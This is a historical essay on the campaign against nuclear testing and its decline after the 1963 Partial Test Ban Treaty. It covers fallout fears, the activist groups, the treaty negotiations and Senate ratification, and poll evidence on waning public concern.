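# The Decline of the Anti-Nuclear Movement after the 1963 Test Ban

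## What was the campaign against nuclear testing?

The campaign against nuclear testing was an international protest movement to stop governments from setting off nuclear explosions. It emerged in the mid-1950s, when radioactive debris from American and Soviet hydrogen bombs began to appear in rain, milk and bone. On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them to continue underground. Within a few years most of the movement had dissolved, though the same governments went on testing and building weapons. Mass protest did not return until the late 1970s.

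### Fallout and strontium-90

Governments test nuclear weapons to find out whether a new design works and what damage it does. For everyone else, what matters most is where the bomb explodes. An explosion in the open air throws radioactive material into the atmosphere. Winds carry it, sometimes around the world, and it settles on land, crops and people as fallout. In an underground test, engineers set off the bomb in a deep shaft or tunnel so that the rock traps the debris. If the rock holds, the fallout is negligible compared with that of an atmospheric test, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*. If the explosion "vents", or breaks through to the surface, it can still release a good deal of fallout.

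Public alarm came to center on strontium-90, one of many radioactive substances in fallout. Robey (2017), in *The Atomic American*, a dissertation on how Americans responded to nuclear weapons, traces its route into the body. Strontium-90 lands on pasture, cows eat the grass, and a little of the strontium passes into their milk. Because strontium resembles calcium, children who drink the milk build it into their bones. Bone tissue renews itself slowly, so the strontium stays there giving off radiation, which scientists already knew could cause leukemia and bone cancer. Its half-life is 28.8 years, so half of what a child takes in would still be radioactive almost three decades later. Early in 1957, a team at Columbia University reported much higher concentrations in children, whose bones were still growing, than in adults.

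In 1958 the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, formed by scientists and members of local consumer groups, began asking children for their baby teeth to track their exposure to strontium-90. Baby teeth take up strontium much as bones do, and they fall out by themselves. Each donor received a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". The survey eventually collected more than 300,000 teeth, according to *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (2023). Medical Xpress (2009) reported that St. Louis children born in 1964 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. This comparison measures exposure, and the number of people who fell ill is much harder to determine.

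Scientists and officials disagreed about how dangerous fallout was. In 1956 the National Academy of Sciences reported that any dose of radiation could cause some genetic mutations. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency that ran the American tests), answered that fallout exposed people to less radiation than natural background sources did, and to far less than medical X-rays, a comparison that Robey accepts as correct. The two sides often used the same data, but supporters of testing gave percentages and opponents gave numbers of people. A 0.2 percent rise in birth defects sounded much less serious than 3,000 more damaged babies across the world. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, told reporters that the danger was "grossly and improperly exaggerated", as Time's *The Atom* quoted him. The measurements then available could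 not settle the argument, and many parents saw the uncertainty itself as a reason to stop testing.

### From the Pacific tests to a movement

The scare over fallout began on March 1, 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Its yield was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, the largest of any American test. The fallout contaminated Marshall Islanders, American servicemen on a nearby atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. In *From Activism to Apathy*, a study of the movement's later decline, the historian Boyer (1984) notes that the fishermen were 85 miles from the test site and that the 1954 tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of ocean. A month after Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, became the first statesman to call for a "stand still"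 agreement on testing.

In the United States the Atomic Energy Commission released little information and played down what it did release, which made newspapers more suspicious. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. The next year the Democratic presidential candidate, Adlai Stevenson, made a halt to hydrogen bomb tests part of his campaign. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary and Nobel Peace Prize winner, appealed against testing in a radio address broadcast in about fifty countries, though not in the United States. Americans read it a few weeks later in the Saturday Review, whose editor, Norman Cousins, was already campaigning against testing.

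Hundreds of readers wrote to Cousins, and many proposed local action. Robey describes a physicist in Palo Alto, California, who drew almost 300 people to the first meeting of a committee against the tests, and two Connecticut mothers who gathered about 2,000 signatures in two weeks and took them to the White House. The campaign therefore had scattered local supporters before it had a national organization.

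### Scientists, SANE and the students

Scientists were the first to organize against nuclear testing. In May 1957 Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, drafted a petition with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. He recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that they mailed it to 25 scientists they knew, got it back signed, and then sent out hundreds of copies from his laboratory with those signatures attached. By June 3 he had some 2,000 American signatures. According to the National Library of Medicine, President Eisenhower complained about scientists who "seem to be out of their own field of competence". In January 1958 Pauling took a wider version to the United Nations. The bound copy in Oregon State University's *Ava Helen and Linus Pauling Papers, 1873-2013* is from Pauling "and 9234 Other Scientists". According to Time, the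 petition eventually had 11,021 signers from 49 countries, more than 200 of them Soviet.

The largest American organization was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. It grew out of a meeting of 27 prominent citizens in New York in June 1957, and its chairmen were Cousins and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker leader. On November 15 it ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times under the headline "We Are Facing a Danger Unlike Any Danger That Has Ever Existed". The 48 signers, who included a geologist, a sociologist and a theologian from Harvard, asked for an immediate end to nuclear test explosions and for United Nations control of outer space, as The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957) reported. People in other towns formed groups to buy space for the advertisement in local papers. Katz's *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy* puts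 SANE at about 130 chapters and 25,000 people by the summer of 1958, though Robey notes some disagreement over the number.

SANE worked mainly through publicity and lobbying. A 1958 advertisement asked readers to write to the president, their congressmen and newspaper editors, and then to organize a local group. A later one, designed by a commercial agency, showed the baby doctor Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Demonstrations began in 1959. In May 1960 SANE filled Madison Square Garden in New York. Temple University Libraries' *SANE, Inc. Greater Philadelphia Council (Pa.) Records* puts the crowd at 20,000. The program ranged from the Republican Alfred Landon to the socialist Norman Thomas, and Harry Belafonte was among the performers. Five thousand of the crowd then marched with Thomas to the United Nations. That October, 5,000 people attended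 a rally in Boston, where they received "Prevent Nuclear War" buttons and an appeal for money, according to a letter in The Harvard Crimson's *Man Must Face Possibility of War* (1960).

SANE's supporters were mostly intellectuals, with some business people. Younger and more impatient opponents of testing joined other groups. In 1958, pacifists in what became the Committee for Nonviolent Action tried to sail a boat, the Golden Rule, into the Pacific test zone, but the Coast Guard stopped them. Students had the Student Peace Union, which began in Chicago in 1959 and opposed the nuclear arms race as a whole. It published periodicals, and over the next few years its national conventions drew hundreds of delegates. The union was small compared with SANE, but it gave campuses an organization of their own.

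### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On October 31, 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a voluntary halt to all testing while they negotiated. In *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Wittner argues that public concern, which SANE and similar groups had helped generate, was a key factor in the agreement. Wittner is the leading historian of the disarmament movement and is sympathetic to it; others give more weight to the diplomats.

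The halt made people more worried about fallout for a time, because all three governments had hurried to finish their tests before the deadline. The United States alone carried out 77 in the first ten months of 1958, slightly more than in the previous four years together. Much of the debris came down in 1959. Strontium-90 showed up in wheat and milk, Congress held hearings, and the Saturday Evening Post ran a two-part series called "Fallout: The Silent Killer".

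By late that year, Boyer reports, 77 percent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue. But the Soviet Union was also observing it, and in polls before 1958 Americans had generally favored a joint agreement while strongly opposing a unilateral halt. Boyer adds that opposition to testing weakened whenever relations with Moscow worsened and recovered when they improved. The 77 percent is also weak evidence of how many people would give time or money to the cause, since agreeing with a pollster takes little effort.

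The moratorium collapsed at the end of August 1961, two weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States and Britain soon followed. On October 30 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, 96 of them American and 79 Soviet.

### Women Strike for Peace

Women Strike for Peace, the last of the big American groups, formed in response to the return of testing. In September 1961 Dagmar Wilson invited a few women to her home in Washington to discuss the danger and the slow response of the existing peace organizations, which men mostly ran. Many of the women belonged to SANE and found it too hierarchical. They called a one-day women's strike for November 1 and spread the word by telephone and chain letter. The turnout is usually given as 50,000 women in 60 cities. *The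 Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) repeats this figure but adds in a note that Amy Swerdlow, a member and historian of the group, traced it to the organizers' own estimates and could not confirm it. It is safer to treat the figure as a rough indication of scale.

The strikers were mostly white, middle-class mothers who described themselves as ordinary housewives. They used this image in their protests, picketing in hats and white gloves with their children beside them. One group rented a fallout shelter, parked it in a shopping center and handed out leaflets from it. Under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison" they urged families to boycott fresh milk, explained how to use powdered milk, and suggested threatening to cancel home deliveries unless someone decontaminated the supply. They also lobbied Congress constantly, and in 1962 they sent 50 women to the disarmament talks in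 Geneva.

Anticommunist investigators had already damaged SANE and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, so the new group kept no membership list that a committee could demand. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of its leaders in December 1962, supporters filled the room with children and handed roses to the witnesses. The hearing embarrassed the committee more than the women. Because the group kept no list, its size in any later year is almost impossible to measure.

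### Britain, Japan and the Easter marches

The movement extended beyond the United States. In Japan, the Lucky Dragon affair prompted housewives and neighborhood groups to carry a petition against hydrogen bombs from door to door. The petition drive led in 1955 to Gensuikyo, the Japan Council against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs, which held yearly conferences around the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Josef Rotblat, the editor Kingsley Martin and the writer J.B. Priestley were among the founders of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in January 1958. According to SNAC's archive catalog *Records of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament*, CND opposed any preparation to fight a nuclear war or to threaten one as national policy, which goes well beyond a test ban. Its supporters became known for their Easter marches between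 London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston.

Other countries copied the marches. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013), a chapter first published in 1998, reports that an estimated 200,000 people took part in 44 marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962. In early 1963, Europeans who favored abolishing nuclear weapons also outnumbered those against, by 9 to 1 in Britain, 21 to 1 in West Germany, 48 to 1 in France and 96 to 1 in Italy. These ratios leave out people without an opinion, and abolition is easy to favor in the abstract, but the direction of opinion would have been clear to any government.

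### Two aims in one demand

The campaign against nuclear testing aimed to end a health hazard, by keeping strontium-90 out of milk and children, and to prevent nuclear war. A test ban served the first aim directly. It served the second indirectly, because governments that cannot test find it harder to develop new weapons and because a first agreement might lead to others. SANE's founders made both arguments in their 1957 advertisement, writing that a halt would stop the contamination and also provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". In April 1958, National Committee for Sane Nuclear Policy's *Nuclear Bombs can Destroy U.S. in War* (1958) combined both concerns in its full title, which adds that tests "are Endangering our Health Right Now". The women who campaigned about milk had first gone on strike under the slogan "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race".

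Groups differed in what concerned them most. CND and the Student Peace Union were concerned mainly with the weapons themselves, while a parent in St. Louis or Connecticut may have signed a petition only because of fallout in milk. According to Robey, fear for children drew in people whom earlier pacifist campaigns had never reached. Robinson writes that ending testing was the most urgent of the women strikers' goals and the one most Americans clearly understood.

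While tests continued in the open air, campaigners did not have to say whether ending fallout or stopping weapons development mattered more to them. The 1963 treaty separated these aims because it banned the atmospheric tests that produced nearly all the fallout but let weapons designers continue their work underground. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that strontium-90 in baby teeth fell sharply after the treaty took effect, both in St. Louis and in the European countries where researchers ran similar studies.

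## What did the 1963 treaty ban, and why did it leave underground tests alone?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear weapon tests in the air, in space and under water, as well as "any other nuclear explosion" there. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that the wider ban was included because American officials saw no way, without extra controls, to tell a bomb test from a peaceful blast, such as one to dig a canal. Each party also promised not to encourage or take part in such explosions by anyone else.

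The treaty allowed underground explosions as long as their radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country. The debris clause, printed in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963), forbids any explosion that "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible. If an underground explosion vented and all its debris came down within the country, the government had not violated the treaty, so the clause protected neighboring states more than people living near the test sites.

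In the preamble, which the National Archives' *test ban treaty* reproduces, the parties said they sought to end all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and were "determined to continue negotiations to this end". They repeated the aim in the debris clause, which they said would not prejudice a later treaty banning all tests, including underground ones. But they set no date for that treaty and no penalty for failing to reach it. A third of the parties could call a conference to amend the 1963 treaty, but an amendment needed a majority that included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so any of those three could block it.

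The treaty did not limit the weapons themselves. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate on September 11, 1963, that it was "in no way a disarmament treaty", according to the record in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). He then read out the Soviet government's reply to Chinese critics, in which Moscow said it remained free to test underground, add to its stockpile and use its weapons if attacked.

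### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides could not agree on how to detect violations. Instruments can pick up the debris of an open-air explosion from far away, but a well-sealed underground explosion can be detected mainly because it shakes the ground, as an earthquake does.

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, trace the argument from its start. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to compare methods of detecting tests. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Someone might have to visit the site of a doubtful tremor. The scientists did not settle who would staff the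 posts or who would decide when a visit was necessary.

After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts reported that small earthquakes resembling a bomb were much more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so more inspections would be needed. The White House's science advisers announced the main findings in January 1959, and the Soviet delegation dismissed them as a diversion. The analysts' figures for small Soviet earthquakes were "too high by a significant factor", but the work was so secret that a review did not find the error for several years. American demands for inspection were therefore based partly on bad data, which the Soviet side had been right to challenge.

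Inspections could help distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but Eisenhower also valued them as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev regarded that as spying, and he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

### Seven inspections a year or three

In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviets usually offered three, until late 1961, when they withdrew the offer and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments.

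In October 1962, an informal conversation in New York between the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, worsened the disagreement over inspections. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean recalled Kuznetsov asking whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. The Soviet side apparently believed that Dean had offered two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide backed him. No interpreter was present, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department digest of the negotiating records.

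On December 19 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting Dean's "offer". Kennedy replied, in a letter held by the American Presidency Project, that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten on-site inspections, a large cut from the twelve to twenty Washington had wanted. Khrushchev had meanwhile persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three and, according to Wittner, felt betrayed.

By the spring of 1963 the United States was formally asking for seven visits a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the visits would work. The Soviet Union would not go above three. There were other obstacles to a full test ban besides the number of visits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, objected to the draft because it set no size below which both sides could legally test. They feared that the Soviet Union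 would secretly carry out tests too small to detect while the United States obeyed the rules. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, they called this a "loophole for clandestine testing" and opposed any treaty that left it open.

More inspections would not have resolved that objection. The Chiefs' views mattered because Secretary of State Dean Rusk had promised at a U.S. Senate hearing in March that any ban would be submitted as a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote. Burr and Montford judge that open opposition from the Chiefs would have defeated such a treaty. Even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on five inspections, the Senate could still have rejected the agreement.

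Khrushchev ruled out any inspection on July 15, 1963, when the final talks opened in Moscow. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records that he refused "even 2 or 3 they had accepted before". He still wanted a full ban, with automatic seismic stations known as "black boxes" to monitor it. Kennedy had already told him that two or three such stations would not be nearly enough.

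The negotiators turned instead to a ban only on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which did not require either side to admit inspectors. They worked from an American and British draft of August 1962 and finished within ten days.

The idea of exempting underground tests came partly from people who wanted to keep testing. Early in 1959 John McCone, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests and letting underground ones continue until the verification problem was solved. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told him this was politically impossible. That April, Eisenhower offered Moscow something close to McCone's proposal, and Khrushchev rejected it, calling for a full ban instead. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, supported the offer, though he had warned weeks earlier that any permitted testing would leave a loophole for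 countries that wanted their own bomb.

### Norman Cousins between Kennedy and Khrushchev

Norman Cousins of SANE helped keep the talks going through the quarrel over numbers. In late 1962 Pope John XXIII asked him to see Khrushchev about relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Cousins first asked Kennedy whether he should carry a message. Kennedy told him to convince Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and that a test ban was an important step toward them. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours in December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy his letter about inspections.

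When the misunderstanding soured the negotiations, Rusk and other officials turned to Cousins again. Kennedy saw him for 80 minutes in March 1963 and telephoned him the day before he left. In April Cousins spent six hours with an angry and suspicious Khrushchev at the Soviet leader's country retreat. Khrushchev finally accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was Kennedy's.

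Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War and wrote a draft for the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen to draw on. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on June 10, announcing a halt to American atmospheric tests and new talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

Wittner calls the speech the catalyst for the treaty. This may be too strong, since the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* dates Khrushchev's invitation to the Moscow talks to June 8, two days before it. Both governments also had their own reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them, Kennedy hoped that a ban would hold back China's nuclear program, and his chief negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted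 to isolate Beijing. Cousins calmed Khrushchev when the talks had nearly stopped, though he did not bring the two sides any closer on the number of inspections. Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later said the April meeting "helped to make history".

Jerome Wiesner gave the wider movement its strongest endorsement. Robinson reports that he credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Linus Pauling, "not the arms controllers inside government", with persuading Kennedy to support the treaty. As Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner was in a position to know, but his remark appeared in Science in 1970, nearly seven years later, and it concerns Kennedy's support for a treaty rather than what the treaty covered.

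In April 1962 Kennedy met his National Security Council to approve a series of atmospheric tests. According to the State Department digest, he asked for little delay between the announcement and the first explosion, to limit publicity, and wanted to know whether a photographer might get a picture of the mushroom cloud. The note-taker added that everyone except the president seemed to think radiation in milk was "no real problem". This suggests that the milk campaign had influenced Kennedy but not his advisers.

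### Accepting half a ban

The leading American campaigners had asked for an end to all tests, but when offered an end to most of them, they worked to get the treaty through the Senate. Kennedy set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban in August 1963. Cousins planned much of its work with congressional leaders and the White House, and debated Edward Teller on television several times. SANE and a group of prominent physicians bought newspaper advertisements supporting ratification. On November 1, two years after its first strike, Women Strike for Peace marched at the United Nations to celebrate the treaty.

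Activists did not necessarily think the job was done. Ethel Taylor, who had organized the 1961 strike in Philadelphia, still described a full test ban as unfinished business in 1988.

Accepting the treaty was nevertheless a reasonable choice in 1963. It would keep new American, Soviet and British fallout out of children's milk, whatever happened next, and its preamble gave campaigners a promise to hold governments to. Opposing it would have put SANE on the same side as Teller, who wanted more testing. In the debate of September 11, Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana said the treaty would not end the arms race, but would be useful if both sides kept it for even a day, because stopping the tests might save infants from death or crippling.

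Critics who wanted disarmament thought the treaty gave a false impression of progress. In a 1970 essay for The New York Review of Books, the journalist I. F. Stone called disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and the 1963 treaty the outstanding example. He thought it had seemed to promise control of nuclear weapons at last. By then he could point to years of further testing, so his essay does not show how many activists had these doubts when the treaty was signed.

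China objected at once and attacked the Soviet position during the talks. Both China and France regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy and refused to sign. Both also had a stake in testing, since France was already testing bombs and China exploded its first in October 1964.

### What the Senate's approval cost

On July 16, 1963, during the Moscow talks, the Joint Chiefs advised McNamara that a ban on all but underground tests would be "militarily disadvantageous". They conceded in the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* that it carried fewer risks than a full ban, partly because underground testing would keep the weapons laboratories busy and their best scientists in place. But they thought only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it.

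Four weeks later they supported the treaty. Rusk and Harriman had assured them that it did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. The Chiefs also decided that the political gains, such as a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing and a brake on the spread of nuclear weapons, outweighed the technical losses. Their support was conditional, however. In the Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they asked for four "safeguards":

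- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, repeated the conditions to Fulbright's committee on August 15. According to Medalia's 2009 report for Congress, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, senators wanted proof that the administration would meet the conditions, so the party leaders, Democrat Mike Mansfield and Republican Everett Dirksen, went to see Kennedy. On September 10 he sent them a letter that gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" and restated the conditions in slightly different words. Dirksen read it to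 the Senate the next day. Medalia credits the letter with securing Dirksen's support, and through him the Senate's.

The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the 66 it needed. Kennedy could not count on that margin in August, though it may make his concessions look excessive. The Foreign Relations Committee had backed the treaty by 16 to 1, but Time reported that several senators in the majority had reserved the right to change their minds. The final count also includes every senator whom the safeguards reassured, so it doesn't show how the treaty would have done without the safeguards.

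Within two months, then, the American government had told other countries that it would seek an end to all testing and had told the Senate that it would test aggressively underground. The two commitments did not strictly conflict, since a government can test while it negotiates. But the promise to test had the support of laboratories, a military program, and senators who had made it a condition of their votes, while the promise to negotiate depended on Soviet agreement and had no such backing at home.

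### The fear of "euphoria"

The Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to take any reasonably safe chance to cheat, but with the safeguards in place they rated the likely gains as a relatively minor factor in the military balance. Their most serious reservations, they wrote, came from the fear of "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance". They thought relief at having a treaty would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defense.

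General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles of the Strategic Air Command, told senators in a secret hearing that the treaty was "not in the best interests of the U.S.", Time reported. Senator John Stennis said afterward that Power doubted whether the country "can or would maintain" its nuclear superiority under the treaty. His doubt that it "would" matched the Chiefs' worry about willpower, though they supported ratification.

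The generals had feared that a reassured public would stop supporting the weapons programs. People who wanted disarmament later described the same relaxation, but regretted that the public had stopped opposing the programs. Wittner writes in a 2023 essay for Foreign Policy In Focus that once fallout was no longer a major public concern, popular pressure to halt testing declined, and with it a chance to choke off the arms race. Both groups were describing what is sometimes called lulling, in which an agreement makes people feel safer than the facts warrant, so they do less. But the generals made their prediction before the Senate voted, whereas Stone and Wittner were looking back, and hindsight makes a decline look easier to foresee than it was.

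The generals also acted on their fear in advance, through safeguards that committed the government to testing and to well-staffed laboratories even if the public lost interest. Campaigners won no similar safeguards for the full ban, such as a deadline or a required report to Congress on the negotiations, so progress depended on public attention, which the treaty was likely to reduce. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing a series of larger underground tests in August 1963, before the Senate had voted.

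## How far did activism and public concern fall?

Within months of the treaty, Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noticed that Americans were losing interest in nuclear weapons. In January 1964 he wrote that peace movements had flourished a year earlier, when the country seemed to be facing up to the problem, but that the "acute concern and frantic search for solutions did not last long" (quoted in Boyer). He thought the easing of the Cuban conflict, the treaty and friendlier relations with Moscow had let people turn to other things.

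Others made similar complaints for years. In 1965 the Catholic journal Commonweal deplored the "lethargy" around the issue, and later in the decade the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote of "something like a conspiracy of silence". A sociologist who studied students' attitudes in 1973 called the atom bomb "a dead issue". Alsop's complaint may be better evidence that concern had fallen than those of campaigners like Rabinowitch, who may find the public too quiet at any time.

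Most measures of the decline after 1963 track activity or salience, which is how often people name an issue as important without being prompted. Far fewer track belief, which is what people think about the issue when asked. Someone can stop talking about nuclear war and still expect to die if one breaks out.

### Delegates, members and marchers

The Student Peace Union collapsed fastest. Its conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates in the early 1960s, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the union disbanded. Boyer's sources for this include a letter he received in 1983, so the number may depend partly on memory. In February 1962 a coalition of campus peace groups had brought 5,000 students to Washington, but other students had also turned to new issues before the union's last convention. By the fall of 1963 a University of Wisconsin group founded in 1962 to oppose testing and the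 arms race was organizing a rally about Vietnam.

SANE survived, but its decline is harder to date. Paradowski (2022), in *SANE (National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy)*, writes that the 1963 treaty "accelerated the decline" in its membership, which would mean SANE was already shrinking. In 1960, after Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated it, SANE barred communists and revoked the charter of its New York branch. Several directors resigned, including Pauling, and the student branch broke away. Paradowski gives no membership count for the 1960s, only a high of 100,000 in 1984, during a new campaign.

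Even an accurate count of members would miss part of SANE's decline as an antinuclear group, because the group shifted its focus toward Vietnam during the 1960s. At a board meeting in July 1966, "Disarmament-Nuclear Tests-Non-Proliferation" was item 9 on a long agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. According to Boyer, SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969.

For Women Strike for Peace, which kept no membership list, there is no later figure to set beside the organizers' 50,000 strikers of 1961.

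Britain's Aldermaston marches drew as many as 150,000 people at their height, according to Wittner's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013). Nigel Young, a scholar of the European movement whom Boyer quotes, wrote that CND and similar groups "faded into insignificance during the mid-1960s".

The largest Easter marches took place in 1964, after the treaty. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* reports that turnout rose from 200,000 people in 13 countries in 1962 to half a million in 20 countries two years later. New countries cannot explain all of the growth, because the average per country also rose, from about 15,000 marchers to 25,000. These figures are estimates, and some people may have marched over other grievances. By contrast, 25 delegates attended the Student Peace Union's last convention that spring.

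American student groups lost interest within months of the 1963 test ban, while marchers in other countries kept going for at least another year. By the late 1960s antinuclear protest had almost vanished everywhere, and Wittner dates the low period from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s.

Some activity continued in the United States. In 1965 more than 2,000 people came to a conference in New York to hear Pauling and other veterans of the test ban campaign. In the late 1960s opponents of a planned antiballistic missile system, meant to shoot down incoming warheads, held rallies, and the Senate approved the system only narrowly. Boyer says that this dispute attracted considerable public attention, but a page later he says that it was confined mainly to strategists, a few columnists and a small band of specialists. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, saw "little public concern" about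 the issue in 1967, two years before the Senate vote.

### Magazines, fiction and pollsters

Boyer writes that the number of articles about nuclear weapons in American periodicals rose sharply in 1954 and "dropped off precipitously after 1963". He gives no yearly counts, so the direction of the change is clear from his account, but not its size. His note for the passage lists, among other sources, Rob Paarlberg's 1973 Foreign Policy article "Forgetting about the Unthinkable".

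Science-fiction stories about nuclear war also multiplied from the mid-1950s to the early 1960s and then became much rarer. Two of the best-known films about nuclear war, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, came out in 1964, but their makers had started work before the treaty.

Pollsters lost interest too. Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (1979) collected about 200 questions that American pollsters had asked since 1944 about whether people expected another world war. Almost none were from after 1963. Pollsters were already asking the question less often in 1962, so there are virtually no data on it for the Cuban missile crisis. Their loss of interest therefore began before the treaty. It also makes the rest of the decline harder to measure, because there are few later polls to show whether the fear of war subsided.

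Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reports that the number of surveys on nuclear war has risen and fallen with the number of magazine articles about it. Surveys peaked after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1963 treaty, and again around the American-Soviet talks on limiting missiles, which began in 1969. Interest therefore seems to have revived briefly during the movement's quiet years, at least among editors and researchers.

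### From 64 percent to 16 percent

Boyer's most dramatic figures come from polls. In 1959, he writes, 64 percent of Americans listed "War (especially nuclear war)" as the nation's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16 percent did. His note cites two works for these figures, and the percentages probably come from different poll questions.

One of the works, *Hopes and Fears of the American People* (1971) by Albert Cantril and Charles Roll, used data that Gallup pollsters had collected, according to TIME's *A Different Fourth*. World Database of Happiness' *Cantril & Roll (1971)* dates the book's interviews to between 1964 and 1971, so the 1959 figure must come from an earlier survey. The likely source is a study by the pollster Hadley Cantril, whose interviewers questioned 1,549 American adults that year, according to World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)*. They asked people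 to imagine their greatest hopes and worst fears for the country, then place the country on a ladder between the two.

According to the World Database of Happiness, in the international version of the study Cantril counted a "fear of war" whenever someone mentioned war in answer to an open question about their fears for themselves or their country. A person who also named other fears would still have counted. The 64 percent is therefore probably the share of Americans who mentioned war when they pictured a bad future, which is a much easier test to meet than naming war as the most urgent problem.

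The other work is a compilation of Gallup polls. Gallup regularly asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" Most people give one answer, so a problem's percentage can fall just because another problem has become more pressing. If the 16 percent comes from this question, it is not comparable to the 64 percent.

Later Gallup results support this reading. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports that in November 1962, only weeks after the crisis, 21 percent mentioned the threat of war, the Cold War or atomic war in general, 3 percent mentioned war with Russia, and 31 percent named Cuba, a total of 55 percent. It is hard to believe that more people gave a war answer to the same question in 1959, a much calmer year. The fair comparison on Gallup's question may be between the 24 percent who gave the first two answers in late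 1962 and 16 percent in 1965. This is a real drop, but it is much smaller than Boyer's figures imply, and it starts from a moment of unusual alarm.

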